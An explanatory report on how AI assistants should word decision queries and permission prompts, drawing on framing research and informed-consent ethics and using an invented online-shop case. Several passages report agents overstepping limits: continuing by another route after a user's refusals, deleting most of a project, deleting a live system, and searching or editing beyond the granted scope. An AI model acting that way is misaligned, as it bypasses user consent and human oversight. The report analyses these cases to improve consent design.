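# Neutral questions and informed consent when an AI assistant asks a user to decide: how to write the question and how to audit it

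## The questions AI assistants ask, and why their wording matters

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that replies to requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as editing files, sending messages, changing settings and spending money. It often stops during a task to ask its user a question. A question is a *decision query* if the assistant will act on the user's answer. "Which database should the project use?" and "May I delete these files?" are both decision queries.

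Psychologists have known for half a century that the wording of a question, the order of the options and the form of the reply can all change what people answer. A slanted question in an opinion survey distorts a statistic, but an assistant that asks one then acts on the answer as if it were the user's own wish. The user has formally agreed to something they might have refused if the question had been worded differently.

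### What assistants ask, and what they do with the answer

The simplest decision query is the clarifying question, which fills a gap in an instruction. For example, "clean up my desktop" may mean sorting the files or deleting them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask where appropriate. The user's answer serves as a further instruction.

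A menu of options is a clarifying question with the possible answers already written. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, documents how this works in software built on its model. Claude writes up to four questions at a time, each with two to four choices. The application displays them and returns the user's selection. Unless the developer gives the user somewhere to type, the user can pick only from the choices Claude wrote.

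An approval request proposes one action and asks for a yes or a no. A yes can authorise more than the user expects. In Anthropic's system, the user can choose to approve and remember, which creates a rule that lets matching actions skip the prompt next time. Even a single approval may cover more than the prompt displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports about agents that work on users' files. One such prompt showed only the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py`, and approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

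Other questions ask about preferences, meaning what the user likes in general. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they want meat or fish, whether they prefer somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. Each question is reasonable, but the assistant shapes much of the choice by deciding which questions to ask and in what order. Banchio regards this as useful when the assistant's aims match the user's and worrying when, for example, advertisers pay for the service. He also notes that the assistant's power is limited because the user still makes the final selection.

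Answers to any of these questions can also become data. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Some permission systems reuse answers more directly. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Two turn a user's decision into a rule for later requests, and another predicts new permissions from a small set of past ones. A slanted question does more damage in these systems because they apply the answer to requests the user was never asked about. Past answers can also be poor evidence of what someone wants. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

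Users' responses also vary with the kind of question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison is loose, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does, and Anthropic published the numbers to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, a 97% approval rate is what one would expect from *approval fatigue*, the habit of accepting requests unread after seeing many of them. The automated check became the default on several of the company's subscription plans in August 2026. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for approval. The remaining questions therefore tend to concern riskier actions, which makes their wording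 matter more.

### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration that wording alone can change people's choices is a pair of questions about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used short questionnaires to ask students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Both groups of students read the same cover story, but one read about the programmes in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

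| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that none will | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will | 22% | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same programme, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 live. B and D are the same gamble. Each version is a *frame*, one of several accurate ways to describe the same options. The *framing effect* is the difference that the frame alone makes to the share of people who choose an option. Here the share choosing the sure option fell from 72% to 22%, a framing effect of 50 percentage points.

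Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky outcomes. On this account people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The first version invites readers to start from 600 deaths and count rescues. Saving 200 people then feels like more than a third of the value of saving 600, so the certain rescue beats a one-third chance of the larger one. Readers of the second version start from everyone alive and count the dead. Losing 400 people feels worse than two-thirds of losing 600, so the gamble looks better. (The theory also lets people weight probabilities unevenly, which pushes in the same direction here.)

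The two wordings may not be quite equivalent. Option A gives the fate of 200 people and leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400, and some readers may take "200" to mean "at least 200". Part of the effect could come from that gap. This still matters to anyone who writes questions for an assistant, because a question that gives only one half of a split leaves the same gap.

The students were answering a hypothetical question in a classroom, and nothing suggests that every rewording would change half the respondents' choices. Tversky and Kahneman call framing effects large and systematic but "by no means universal". They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and the inconsistencies in related problems about gambles persisted when some participants played for real money. A medical example is closer to the statistics that an assistant might quote. The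 preface to *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a research collection, notes that people are far more likely to agree to a procedure when they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10% are dead.

The credit card industry noticed the effect of wording early. Tversky and Kahneman describe a debate over whether shops should pass on the cost of processing credit cards. Industry representatives asked that any price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit card surcharge. The difference was the same under either name, but customers mind paying a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount.

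A user probably wouldn't notice the effect of the wording, because users normally see only one version of a question. Tversky and Kahneman write that people are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how those frames might affect their choices. People would also like their preferences not to depend on the frame, but they are often unsure how to resolve the conflict when someone points it out. In the disease problem, for example, it is not obvious which of the two answers a person should give up.

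### Preferences that people form while answering

That last difficulty suggests a worse problem than bad wording. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, an article that predates the book of the same name, argues that for many choices people have no fixed wish that a slanted question could distort and a better one recover. They form their preferences on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than looking them up on a "master list".

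His main evidence comes from experiments that he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

Both bets pay 9 chips on average. When asked to choose between them, the gamblers split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had *chosen* the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when setting a price and on the odds when choosing.

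The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They tried stronger incentives, controlled for order and income, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. The effect also occurs outside gambling. Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, in which 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups got the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those values, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saves more lives.

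An assistant can get opposite rankings of the same plans by asking "Which plan do you want?" and "What would you pay for each plan?", even though the two questions seem to ask the same thing. Neither ranking is more real than the other. The user's answer may also not last, because people change their preferences while deciding, a finding that Simon (2008) takes from the same literature.

The claim has limits. Slovic makes it about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in markets where people faced the same decision repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. The review *Values and preferences* points out that much depends on what "constructed" means, since all preferences are constructed if the word means only that context affects them. A user who has refused for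 years to share customer data is unlikely to form a new view while reading a prompt. But assistants also ask many questions about unfamiliar choices, such as which of two software libraries to use, and users may well form a view on these while reading the options.

In such cases, Slovic says, using a borrowed comparison, people who design a valuation survey should see themselves as architects helping to build a defensible answer, not as archaeologists uncovering one. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to form them and has to do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that writes its own questions is in much the same position as the doctor.

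### The shop case, and kinds of influence

An invented case makes the differences between kinds of influence easier to see. An assistant runs a small online shop, and it asks the owner whether to move the shop to a new host tonight. The move saves $40 a month. Of every 100 such moves, 2 cause an outage, which costs about $300 in sales. The assistant asks:

> "Shall I move your shop to the faster, cheaper host tonight? 98% of moves go smoothly."

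This is a *leading question*, one whose wording suggests or presupposes an answer. The question is easier to judge once we list the other ways the assistant could have influenced the owner.

| Kind of influence | What it does | Example in the shop case |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Supplies a relevant fact | "Two in 100 such moves cause an outage." |
| Recommending | States openly which option the assistant favours | "I recommend the move." |
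| Rational persuasion | Tries to change the owner's mind with reasons and evidence she can check | "You asked me to cut fixed costs. Here are both hosts' price lists." |
| Nudging | Changes how the choice is laid out and leaves every option open | The "move tonight" box already has a tick in it. |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | "This move has never caused an outage." |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or impairs the owner's reasoning | "A responsible owner wouldn't leave this until tomorrow." |

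The definitions of the last four follow Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat deception as a type of manipulation and distinguish both from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices. Rational persuasion, as they define it, succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. The guilt in the last row of the table, by contrast, gives the owner nothing to weigh and works best if she does not stop to think.

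A prompt can inform a user without recommending a choice. For its experiment on permission rules, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts that describe the agent's action and do not recommend approving it. An owner may want a recommendation, and giving one is a problem only when it is hidden in what looks like a plain question.

The leading version does that. Its one figure is accurate, since 98 in 100 moves go smoothly. But the facts of the case don't support calling the new host "faster", and the sentence praises the host before the owner has considered anything. It gives only the favourable half of the odds, and leaves out what an outage would cost, how much the move saves, and the option of keeping the present host.

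Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, this is manipulation only if it *deliberately* circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. A developer who picked the 98% figure because it draws more approvals would meet that test, but a model that had only absorbed the style of advertising copy might not, and it is hard to say what deliberation would mean for a model. OpenAI's commitment to its models "avoiding steering users with an agenda" has the same difficulty, because a question can push users towards an answer without anyone having an agenda. An auditor can examine a question's text and measure its effect on people's answers, but can't observe intentions. *Steering* is therefore the more useful term for most purposes. It covers any push towards one answer that comes from how a question is constructed, whether or not anyone intended it.

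The most serious case is *preference manipulation*, where manipulation changes what a person says they want and the changed answer then seems to justify the action. Suppose the owner has no settled view about hosting, reads the leading version of the question and replies, "Yes, I'd like the faster one." The assistant can now cite this apparent preference for speed as its reason for the move and apply it again the next time it chooses a supplier, although the idea came only from its own question.

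## What counts as a neutral question

The assistant's question to the shop owner is plainly slanted, but it is harder to say what a neutral version would look like, because people use "neutral" in at least four ways. Some call a question neutral if people would give the same answers to any equivalent wording, a standard this report calls stability. A second standard, balance, requires the question to treat each option evenly. A third, disclosure, requires that the asker could explain every choice of wording without embarrassment. The fourth, reflection, requires the user's answer to match what they would say when well informed and after reflection. A question can meet one of these standards and fail another.

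### Stability

Stability matters because a person who says yes to one wording and no to another that describes exactly the same options can't be responding to the options. An auditor can also look for such differences without guessing at anyone's intentions, which is useful when a language model wrote the question. OpenAI already holds its models to a version of this standard when users ask the questions. Under its Model Spec, the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and one example requires the same mark for identical proofs by students named Mike and Maria.

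But a bad question can produce stable answers. If two versions of the shop question both leave out what an outage costs, owners may answer them identically because both versions mislead them in the same way. Approval fatigue causes a similar problem, because someone who accepts every request unread will give the same answer whatever the wording.

The standard can also be too demanding. If Slovic is right that people form many preferences while answering, then for some unfamiliar choices, there may always be a rephrasing that changes people's answers, whatever the original wording. When people do answer two wordings differently, as in the disease problem, the difference alone doesn't show which wording is at fault. Stability works better for comparing wordings that are all accurate and complete, with some tolerance for small differences.

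### Balance

A mediator would probably start with balance. The assistant doesn't know how much the owner values $40 a month against a small risk of losing sales, so it should describe both hosts in the same terms and let her weigh them. Anyone can check for balance by reading the question, without running an experiment. The shop question fails this check because it describes only one of the two hosts.

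Giving options equal treatment can mislead the user when the options are unequal. Suppose a developer has to choose between two software libraries, and one has a known, unfixed security hole. To list three strengths and three weaknesses for each, the assistant would have to pad one list and trim the other, and the developer would think the libraries were comparable. OpenAI avoids this by asking its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. It also warns them against "false neutrality". For example, a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should get a yes, without a survey of perspectives. Proportion is harder to check than equal length, though, because someone has to judge the evidence first.

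People can disagree about whether an answer is neutral even when it looks fair. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer gives advantages and drawbacks for both, while the rejected one lists only reasons to adopt. But the approved answer begins with the point that adopting can save a life. That may be a relevant fact or may steer the user towards adoption, and a word count can't determine which.

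Balance also depends on how the asker divides up the options. A user might be asked whether to move the shop tonight, tomorrow or on Sunday, or to leave it where it is. Even if all four options are described in matching terms, three of them are to move.

The standard is easier to defend if it requires only that the assistant give the same kinds of facts about each option. If the assistant states the price of one option, for example, it should state the price of the other. It need not list the same number of advantages for each.

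### Disclosure

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a disclosure test in *Nudge*, their 2008 book on how the layout of a choice affects what people choose. They borrow it from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The same test applies to a question. For example, the shop question would be hard to defend if a note under it read "We show only the success rate because more people then say yes."

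Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, includes a similar test. By this test, if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

The test works well on askers who know they are influencing the answer. It works less well on askers who are embarrassed by different things, such as a sales team that sees a countdown clock as ordinary marketing and would happily explain it. It also misses askers who don't realise that their wording has an effect. A model's explanation that "faster, cheaper" is a summary might be sincere, but it might not match the process that produced the words.

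Telling people about an influence doesn't necessarily remove it, either. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, published in 2015, George Loewenstein and three colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they were too ill to speak for themselves. The form came with a default answer. Some people learned about the default before they chose, and others afterwards, when they could revise their choices. The default still affected their choices. An asker can therefore fully disclose an influence and still benefit from it.

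Designers can still use disclosure to check themselves before they release anything. It also gives them a reason to state opinions openly, since a hidden opinion is usually what would be awkward to explain.

### Reflection

Reflection comes closest to explaining why slanted wording matters, because a slanted question can produce an answer that the user wouldn't stand by on reflection. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to the same idea when they say that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI compares its models to a high-integrity human assistant and wants them to help users "make their own best decisions".

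The shop case shows why this standard is not enough on its own. The average loss from outages is $6 per move (2% of $300), against a saving of $40 in the first month alone. Most owners who knew this would agree to the move, unless they had a big sale the next morning. The leading question therefore probably gets the answer that the owner would give on reflection, so it passes, even though it uses unsupported praise and gives only half of the odds. If only the answer mattered, an assistant could use any wording that works, as long as it had guessed correctly what was good for the user.

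Nobody can observe the reflective answer directly, either. An auditor can give people all the facts and plenty of time, but their answers may still depend on how the question is asked. Slovic's gamblers had to think about their bets, and their rankings still depended on the form of the question. Preference manipulation makes this problem worse, because the user may reflect sincerely and endorse a preference that came from the question.

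The idea is more helpful for deciding what to put in a question. A fact is *material* if knowing it could change an informed user's answer. The $300 is material for the shop owner, but the new host's logo isn't.

### No wording without a frame

Thaler and Sunstein also make the best-known objection to seeking neutrality, arguing in *Nudge* that no design is neutral. They imagine the director of a city's school cafeterias, who finds that students take more of whatever food she puts in prominent places. She could arrange the food for the students' health, at random, for profit, or to please the suppliers who offer her bribes, but she has to arrange it somehow.

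The same is true of a decision query. One option has to come first, the assistant has to choose some words over others, and something happens if the user never replies. Not asking doesn't avoid this, because the assistant's own default then applies. OpenAI similarly treats refusing to discuss a controversial topic as an agenda of its own, since silence implicitly endorses the status quo.

This is a good objection to defining neutrality as the absence of influence, but it doesn't show that all arrangements are equally bad. The cafeteria director has to put something at eye level, but she doesn't have to sell that spot to a supplier. An assistant can shuffle the options for each user, so that no option gains from its position across users as a whole, although each user still sees one particular order. It can also report the 2 outages and the 98 smooth moves together. Neutrality is then a matter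 of degree, and anyone who calls a question neutral should name the other wordings they compared it with.

Another difficulty is that a listener can infer something about what the speaker has in mind from the choice between two logically equivalent phrases. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this *information leakage* in their 2006 paper *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. In one experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When the experimenter then asked for the half-empty cup, people tended to pick the one that had started full. "Half full" and "half empty" describe the same quantity, but speakers tend to use "half empty" when the level has gone down, and listeners know this.

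Leakage undermines the simple argument for stability. A patient whose surgeon quotes the survival rate for an operation may reasonably infer that the surgeon thinks well of the odds. If the surgeon had quoted the death rate, the patient might have taken it as a warning. Her answers to the two wordings can differ without any mistake on her part, because the surgeon's choice of words is evidence of the surgeon's opinion. This probably doesn't account for every framing effect, but an auditor who finds one can't assume that the users were irrational.

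In the shop case, an owner who reads that 98% of moves go smoothly may infer that the assistant favours the move. If the assistant does favour it after checking both hosts carefully, her inference is correct, but she has received a recommendation without a label or reasons. If the phrase came from a template, she has inferred advice that nobody gave. Sher and McKenzie studied how people understand other people, and users may read more or less into a machine's phrasing than into a person's. The owner has less need to guess if the assistant states its recommendation or says it has none.

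### Whether neutrality rules out advice

Neutrality can be taken to apply to how the assistant describes the options, which leaves it free to share useful opinions separately. A doctor can describe two treatments evenly and then say which one she would choose. A patient who disagrees can ignore her recommendation and still have everything he needs to decide. The shop owner can't ignore the praise in the leading question in the same way, because it is part of the description.

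A labelled recommendation may still influence people, perhaps more than a couple of adjectives would, because a user in a hurry may read nothing else. An assistant therefore has reason to hold back when the choice depends mostly on the user's feelings or values. OpenAI seems to draw the line roughly there. When a user in one of its examples asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when things began to change. The rejected reply says yes. But when a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the approved reply offers a summary of both plans and adds that the free one may be enough for quick coding hints and help with emails. In that case the assistant knows the relevant facts and the user has stated the need. OpenAI is stricter about recommending paid plans because of the conflict of interest. Its models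 should avoid steering users towards them unless that clearly fits the user's goals and circumstances.

Advice can easily get into a question, as another approved example shows. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. The assistant explains that its mistakes could be hard to undo. It proposes what it calls a safe approach, which is to show the list of newsletters first and archive the emails so the user can recover them, and asks whether that sounds good. This question is much better than the shop question because it gives a reason and invites changes, but the word "safe" recommends the option while describing it. The assistant could have said that deletion frees up space but may be permanent and that archived emails remain recoverable, and then suggested archiving.

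### What the developers' documents require

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Read literally, this would stop an assistant from correcting a dangerous mistake. The October 2025 version has a narrower rule, which forbids the assistant to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising some viewpoints while leaving out others. The assistant may argue a side when the user asks it to. In one example, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, and refusing is treated as a mistake. If the conversation seems to conflict with the user's own long-term goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision.

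As the shop case showed, a rule about agendas doesn't cover questions slanted by accident. OpenAI's separate honesty rule has the same gap, because it covers withheld facts only when the assistant withholds them *deliberately*.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. The ban on seeking revenue covers OpenAI and other language model providers, but not the businesses that use their models. In one example, a store called Acme instructs its assistant to steer customers who ask about competitors back to Acme's products, and OpenAI approves of a reply that does so. Developers can also override the default of presenting an objective view, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has done this. In ChatGPT, the assistant must not let customisation by third parties undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Outside ChatGPT, someone using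 a shopping or banking assistant can't conclude from the Model Spec that its questions are neutral.

OpenAI has updated the document twice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on steering, though both updates also included smaller edits.

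Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on the method of influence. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's capacity to reason, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rules out manipulating users for their own good more directly than a rule about agendas does. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and be somewhat reticent about its own opinions. In ordinary work, it wants Claude to give honest opinions and point out when a plan looks mistaken, while leaving the decision to the person who has to make it.

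*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes that assistants go further. It contains draft text that developers could add to documents like these. The author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative. The author invented four scenarios, wrote the advice an AI ought to give in each, and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The real assistants often analysed the question in detail as the user had posed it, when the author thought they should have questioned the framing. This is one person's judgement of a few replies, but the omission matters for decision queries because a well-worded choice between two options is little use to someone who needs a third.

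Under Forethought's draft, an assistant gives a recommendation when a user asks for one and it has enough context. It also points out when a user has framed a decision as a choice between two options but others exist. If the stakes are unusually high, it may ask whether the user should decide quickly, alone and with the information they have. The draft's rule of thumb, which resembles the reflection standard, is whether the user would thank the assistant for the challenge, at the time or in hindsight.

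In one scenario, an aide to a US senator asks which two or three health bills to prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that can pass and that play well in her state. The model answer ranks the bills by those criteria, then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic preparedness bill that does badly on both but could matter enormously. This works well because the aide can see where the requested advice ends and the assistant's own concern begins.

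In another scenario, an OpenAI executive is about to divide computing power among teams that will all lobby for more. In the model answer, the assistant asks whether to decide quickly based on who argues most persuasively or to use a more structured process. This is a leading question, since hardly anyone would pick the first option. The assistant does better later in the conversation, when it recommends more computing power for the team that works on keeping AI systems under control and admits that it is partly thinking of the benefit to society as well as the company's near-term priorities. When the executive rejects the idea, the assistant says it disagrees, then helps explain the smaller allocation honestly.

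The documents disagree mainly about whether an assistant should have its own view of what is good for the user and for society. Forethought says the assistant has such a view and may raise it openly, while OpenAI tells it to have no independent agenda. An assistant can satisfy both if it mentions a relevant fact once and does not return to it. But an assistant that keeps choosing which social considerations to mention has a great deal of influence, even if it labels each one. For the questions assistants ask before acting, the useful part of Forethought's proposal is the narrower idea that an assistant should mention a good option the user has overlooked, and say when a decision deserves more time or another person's opinion.

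Written rules also describe what a developer wants, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models from six developers followed rules written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. Developers have since replaced both models, and the 2,360 prompts covered the rules in general rather than the questions assistants ask users. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular assistant's questions steer people still has to examine those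 questions.

### A working standard

A usable standard can take the parts of each idea that hold up. A decision query is neutral enough to act on if it meets four conditions:

1. **Facts.** The query gives the material facts about every option, including refusal, completely and accurately.
2. **Stability.** Answers stay the same across equally accurate wordings, to within an *equivalence margin*, the largest framing effect that the auditor has decided in advance to treat as negligible.
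3. **Advice.** The assistant labels any recommendation as its own, gives reasons for it, and keeps it separate from the description of the options.
4. **Refusal.** Refusing is as easy as accepting.

The condition on refusal addresses the cafeteria problem. Some outcome has to follow when the user says no or does nothing, so the user needs an easy way to resist any remaining influence. Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge includes a similar requirement, that people can avoid it with little effort or expense. An interface can fail this condition even when the text of the question is fair. For example, an assistant might offer a button for yes but require a typed explanation for no, or it might remember a yes permanently but ask again every morning after a no. The condition still allows a developer to make acceptance *harder* than refusal before something irreversible, such as deleting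 a customer database.

The conditions can conflict. A question that lists every fact may be so long that nobody reads it, which is why the first condition covers only material facts. A recommendation can also shift answers, so an auditor who compares wordings should keep the recommendation the same in all of them. Otherwise the test measures the effect of the recommendation as well as the wording.

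The shop's question, which offers a move to "the faster, cheaper host tonight", fails on facts because it leaves out information and makes an unsupported claim about speed. There is no point in testing its stability yet, since that test only makes sense between accurate wordings. The question also fails on advice. "Cheaper" is true, but together with "faster" it works as a recommendation that the assistant has neither labelled nor explained. Whether refusing is as easy as accepting depends on the interface, but the sentence offers only one thing to agree to, and "tonight" adds an unexplained deadline.

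A better version might read:

> "I can move your shop to a new host tonight, or you can keep the current one. Moving would save $40 a month. Of every 100 such moves, 98 go smoothly and 2 cause an outage, which costs about $300 in sales. If you keep the current host, your bill stays the same and you avoid the risk of the move. I recommend moving, because the average outage cost is $6 per move and you would save $40 in the first month."

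Under the text, two buttons of the same size would read "Move tonight" and "Keep the present host". An owner who distrusts the recommendation can skip the second paragraph without missing any fact she needs. The description still mentions moving before staying and the 98 before the 2, so an auditor would reverse each order separately and check whether owners' answers change by more than the margin.

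## When to ask, and when a yes counts as consent

The rewritten question gives the shop owner what she needs to decide, but she can press "Move tonight" without reading it, and the software will still start the move. Pressing the button doesn't establish that she consented, or that the assistant should have interrupted her at all.

### The elements of consent

Medicine has long faced this problem, because a signature on a hospital form doesn't show that the patient read it. In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of the term. In the full sense, a person consents by deliberately authorising someone to act, with a substantial understanding of what that involves and without being controlled by others. In the institutional sense, a person consents by doing what the rules require, such as signing the form. A patient who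 signs without reading has given only institutional consent. An agent's software normally checks only for institutional consent, because it can register only a click.

Writers on medical ethics usually divide consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity and authorisation. An approval request can fail on any of them.

A request discloses enough if it gives the material facts about the action, such as what will change, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, because practitioners already weigh this when they decide. Some material facts lie outside the action. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several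 steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains raw invoice rows. A prompt that describes only the next step omits the fact that would make the user refuse.

Consent also requires that users understand what they are agreeing to, since people can see a fact without taking it in. Developers can check this by asking test users what will happen if they press yes and if they don't. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a conventional approval prompt scored 57% on comprehension, compared with 82% for people whose screen spelled out the consequence.

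A yes is voluntary only if the user could have said no without the assistant wearing them down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways for users to avoid constant prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or turn off every permission prompt, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. Someone who turns off the prompts may just want the questions to stop, without wanting to give the agent so much power.

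A refusal must also have an effect. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. This might have been harmless, because agents are built to look for alternatives. But "don't read my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password" are different instructions, and a user can't indicate which one they mean with a single "Deny" button.

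Capacity means the person is able to make this kind of decision. A child or someone in a crisis may lack it, and an assistant often can't tell. A user who doesn't know what a shell command does still has capacity. She needs a better explanation, and nobody should take the decision away from her.

The person must also have the authority to give permission. An employee may fully understand a database deletion but have no right to approve it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists four conditions for effective human oversight: authority to act, the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. A human "in the loop" who sees only the final output may have none of these.

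Authorisation, the last element, is the act of giving permission, and a good guess about what the user wants can't replace it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. The system was right 85.1% of the time, so about one prediction in seven was wrong. The participants also often granted too much or too little access, so even a correct prediction can repeat a user's mistake. A user could choose to let such a system decide for her, but that choice is a broad standing permission and needs its own informed consent.

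### What a yes covers

A user may understand a request and still grant broader permission than she intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to search for pricing data in a sales folder. The user presses "Always Allow" because she is tired of prompts. Her permission covers any use of the search tool, not just searches of that folder, so when the agent later searches her whole home directory, no new prompt appears. A prompt should therefore name the folder, the recipient or the spending limit, and the software should enforce that restriction.

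Even an enforced limit may allow more than the task requires. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the practitioner had not requested.

A permission can also last longer than the user intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report from a user of the code editor Cursor who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user wanted a particular clean-up, but the setting had no end date. A permission can last for one action, one task, one session or until the user revokes it, and the prompt should specify which. Li and colleagues' system controls scope very finely but can't yet express a limit such as "allow for today".

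Bundling means treating one yes as permission for several things. "Move my shop" might include copying the customer list, changing the web address settings and cancelling the old hosting contract. The owner may want to move the shop but keep the old contract for a month in case something breaks. The assistant should ask for two permissions separately if a sensible user might want to give one without the other.

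Asking for separate approval of every step is no better than bundling the steps into one request. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an Amazon coding tool that deleted and recreated a live system, followed by a thirteen-hour outage. Amazon's engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but on this account nobody had authorised it to decide that deletion was the right fix. The article notes that a log could show 47 approvals without showing what they would lead to together. An assistant can avoid both problems by asking for approval of the intended result and its main side effects, then asking again only if it needs to depart from them.

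Users should be able to withdraw a permission about as easily as they gave it. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found that users could change their permission policies later, an option that most of the academic proposals they reviewed had overlooked. Users also need to be able to find the permissions they have given, and one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* asked for a permanent place to see which ones are active. Withdrawing permission doesn't undo an email already sent or a password already read, so a prompt for such an action should say that it can't be undone.

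A user can't consent on behalf of other people. The shop owner can authorise the move for her business, but her customers' addresses also go to the new host, and an outage affects anyone trying to place an order. Sometimes another party can add a check. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* considers an agent that buys an airline ticket its user didn't want. The company running the agent could have required explicit approval, and the user could have refused to let the agent make purchases. The airline could also have required a human's consent before selling the ticket.

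### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking about everything would protect nobody for long. A simple rule compares what the question could save with what it costs:

> Ask if the chance that the user would refuse × the cost of an unwanted action > the cost of interrupting.

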